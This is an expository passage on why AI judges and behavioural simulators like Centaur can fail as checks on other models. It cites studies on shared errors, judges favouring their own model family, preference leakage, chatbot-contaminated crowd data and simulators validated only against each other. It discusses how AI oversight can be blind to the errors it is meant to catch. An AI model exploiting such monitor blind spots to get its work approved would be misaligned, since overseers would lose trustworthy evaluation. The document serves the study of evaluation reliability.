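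Shared errors are hardest to notice when the judge and the system it checks are about equally capable. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had AI judges compare answers that a model had improved with and without user feedback. When the small Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the far stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version with feedback 80.8% of the time, and Qwen3-8B itself did so 67.6% of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that version only 54.6% of the time, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash judging its own answers. The users had noticed problems that neither Gemini model could reliably detect.

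None of these studies included a behavioural foundation model. Centaur might share fewer errors with an assistant than another assistant would, because it learned to reproduce human mistakes. But it keeps Llama's original weights and presumably many of its gaps in knowledge. A developer can measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both checks miss. If each check misses 10% of 200 planted faults, both should miss about 2 of the same faults if their errors are independent, and about 11 if their errors correlate at 0.5. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend estimating shared mistakes from a small set of trusted examples.

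### Judges that favour their relatives

If two models share a mistake, one will mark the other's wrong answer as right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), judge models marked answers to hard questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

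Researchers disagree about whether judges also favour their own answers because they wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that a judge often picks its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge picked it as often. On average, question difficulty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, though. In one dataset, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points.

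The bias extends to other models in the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges. Adjusting for human ratings of the same answers didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it, because wording from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%.

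An AI judge can even favor a model because it was trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. Their leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student, the model trained on its answers, with the average win rate from two judges. If GPT-4o gives its student 62% and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 12 points higher, or 24% of the average. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were 24% and 28% for the two small models. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, they were close to zero, so leakage isn't inevitable. Leakage grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data.

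The same thing could happen if a company trained an assistant on Llama's answers and then used Centaur to predict how users would rate it. The company could check by having people compare the assistant with one trained on another model's answers. If Centaur's predictions favor the Llama-trained assistant by a wider margin than people's judgments do, the company should suspect leakage.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

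Crowd workers' answers are a poor basis for training or testing a simulator of people if the workers got those answers from a chatbot. The test could even overstate the simulator's accuracy, since one language model may predict another's answers more easily than a person's.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far of how often online research participants use AI to complete studies. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35% and relied on workers' own reports or on error-prone detection software. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their records on Prolific, which recruits research participants. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the share didn't rise over time. Although 68% of the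 workers had used it for at least one submission, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

The true figure could be higher, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and three quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services. It could also be lower, because many Prolific workers rarely use ChatGPT. Either way, contamination near 1% barely distorts an average. Suppose that all machine-made answers in the seasons example are B, the accurate answer. If 1% of answers were machine-made, support for A would fall from 73% to 72.3%. If 35% were, it would fall to 47%, and the majority would appear to prefer B.

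A small project can still be unlucky. If one of its ten raters uses a chatbot throughout, a tenth of its data is machine-made, and the project probably wouldn't notice. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 with a recorded payment decision where the instructions had explicitly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector doesn't screen.

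Even some researchers who know that AI-written answers can contaminate human data submit such answers themselves. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 155 people about collecting human data, nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which hadn't told them not to. The respondents' most common reason for crowdsourcing was to evaluate model output.

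Developers can avoid the problem by supervising raters in person or by using older data. For example, Bourgin and colleagues published their collection of choices between gambles in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. For new online data, Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies, which makes sense because a few workers cause most of the problem.

### Simulators that vouch for each other

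Human tests are expensive, so a developer may check a new simulator against an older one that has been validated against people's ratings. If the old simulator's ratings correlate with people's at 0.9, and the new simulator's correlate with the old one's at 0.9, the new simulator's correlation with people could be as low as 0.62. If a third simulator correlates with the second at 0.9, its correlation with people could be as low as 0.22. These are worst cases, but comparisons between simulators would not reveal them.

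*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that when judge models rated samples of other models' behaviour, their ratings agreed with how those models had described themselves. Human ratings of the same samples didn't. A developer who used only judge models would have concluded that a model's account of its own character is accurate. The paper notes that the usual precautions, such as using several judges and swapping the order of answers, don't remove a bias that all the judges share.

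In the seasons example, two simulators that have both learned the date of the Earth's closest approach to the Sun might both predict that raters will choose B. They would agree perfectly and be wrong about 73% of the raters. The remedy is to make people the last check in every chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues did this when they trained their user simulator to fool an AI judge and then tested it on 360 human judges.

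### People who change

A simulator with fixed weights describes people as they were when researchers collected its data. A simulator fitted to the first round of Jain and colleagues' study, for example, would have missed how much the raters improved with practice. As more people use chatbots daily, they may learn to spot typical chatbot errors or come to trust fluent answers more, and a simulator with fixed weights would miss either change.

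A developer could detect such a change with fairly few judgments: about 235 fresh, independent ones would give an 80% chance of noticing the improvement that practice brought those raters, from 75.1% to 82.7%. But people could start to make different mistakes while the average stays the same, so the developer should also compare individual items.

In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) build this kind of check into their plan for automating psychology. Simulated participants help find promising results, and experiments with people then test which ones hold. The simulator is also trained on the new human data so that it keeps matching real behaviour. Schröder and colleagues recommend validating a model against human responses for every new application. People change, which is a reason to repeat the validation for old applications too.

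### Theories built on simulated participants

The best evidence that researchers can avoid this circularity comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, in which the AutoCog system developed psychological theories using only Centaur's simulated choices. The theories were about how people choose between two products described by up to five scores of differing reliability. AutoCog started from two classic rules, Take-The-Best and Tallying. Under Take-The-Best, a person compares the products on each score, from most to least reliable, and decides based on the first one that differs. Under Tallying, the person chooses the product that wins on more scores.

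In each of 25 cycles, a language model designed two experiments to tell the current pair of theories apart. Centaur simulated 25 participants in each experiment, and a language model judged which theory fitted their choices better. AutoCog then rewrote the losing theory. One of the two final theories resembles Take-The-Best, except that people decide on a single score only if the products differ enough on it, relative to their other differences. Otherwise, they weigh all the scores together. In the other, people compare each difference with the largest one they can see, so one big advantage can outweigh several small ones.

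The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments from a separate AutoCog run that had used human participants from the start. That run was published in 2026, so Centaur can't have trained on its experiments. The table gives each theory's mean squared error in predicting the share of people who chose a product, and the square root of that figure as a typical error.

| Theory | Developed on | Squared error | Typical error |
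|---|---|---|---|
| Tallying | classic rule | 0.161 | 40 points |
| Take-The-Best | classic rule | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Differences relative to the largest | Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Modified Take-The-Best | Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Two theories from the human run | people | 0.018 | 13 points |

The better Centaur theory came close to the theories developed on people, even though those had the advantage that AutoCog had derived them from the same ten experiments. The paper's explanation is that Centaur only had to respond enough like people to favour the better of two theories. It didn't have to predict the exact share of people who would choose each product.

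The comparison with the classic rules is less impressive than it looks, because both rules ignore the size of the differences between products. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated the theories, can also draw on a lot of psychology and might have produced sensible ones even with a much worse simulator. Repeating the search with a deliberately poor simulator would show how much Centaur contributed.

The result also comes from a single run on a task that suited Centaur. Centaur's training data included a simpler version of the task with yes-or-no scores. Participants got no feedback and the choices didn't depend on one another, so the search avoided the long sequences in which Namazova and colleagues found Centaur least realistic. Only the final test on people could show that the theories didn't just describe Centaur.

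### When a model tells us about people

Philosophers use the term "surrogative reasoning" for learning about one thing by studying a model of it, as an engineer does by putting weight on a scale model of a bridge. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, asks what would justify a psychologist in drawing conclusions about people from a language model. On one view, the model must share relevant properties with its target, as the small bridge shares the large one's proportions. On another, the justification depends on how scientists build and use the model, and on whether it supports sound inferences.

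Language models add a difficulty because nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. Reliabilists answer that we may trust such a process if it has been right often enough. Their opponents reply that a faulty procedure can also produce right answers, so we have to examine how the model works. Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly, which supports the opponents because its good scores on ordinary lists had not revealed that it lacked a human memory limit.

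For a reliabilist, whether the check is circular depends on who supplied the data behind the model's record of predicting people. The ten human experiments count towards that record, but agreement with another simulator doesn't. The record also applies only to the kind of task it comes from. Flórez Sánchez calls it careless to extrapolate predictive success from one mental domain to another without further scrutiny, and concludes that language models are useful for exploration but that researchers still need to collect human data.

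Reliabilism seems good enough for a developer who can keep testing the simulator on the relevant task. It helps little with rare harms, or with work that people can't evaluate, because nobody can assemble a track record for the simulator in those cases. There, opponents have a stronger case for demanding to understand the mechanism, although interpretability research can't yet provide that understanding for a model of Centaur's size.

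### Errors that people share with the models

Fresh human data can fix most of these problems. New experiments avoid contamination, supervising participants keeps chatbot answers out of the data, and regular retesting shows when a simulator is out of date. Testing people also shows whether two simulators agree because they are both right.

Human judgments can correct only some of the errors that the simulator shares with the system under review. If people know better than both models, as the users who gave feedback did, their judgments will expose the error. But language models learn from what people write, so they also pick up misconceptions that most people hold. In the seasons example, the chatbot, the simulated rater and most of the real raters could all accept the sentence about July, so more human ratings wouldn't expose the error. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared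 by people and models limits every test that relies on human labels, including their own.

This is the only case that is truly circular, and avoiding the circularity takes evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as an astronomical table, a program that runs or fails, or a fault that someone planted on purpose. Developers can't get by with much less of this evidence. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the ground-truth data needed by more than half.
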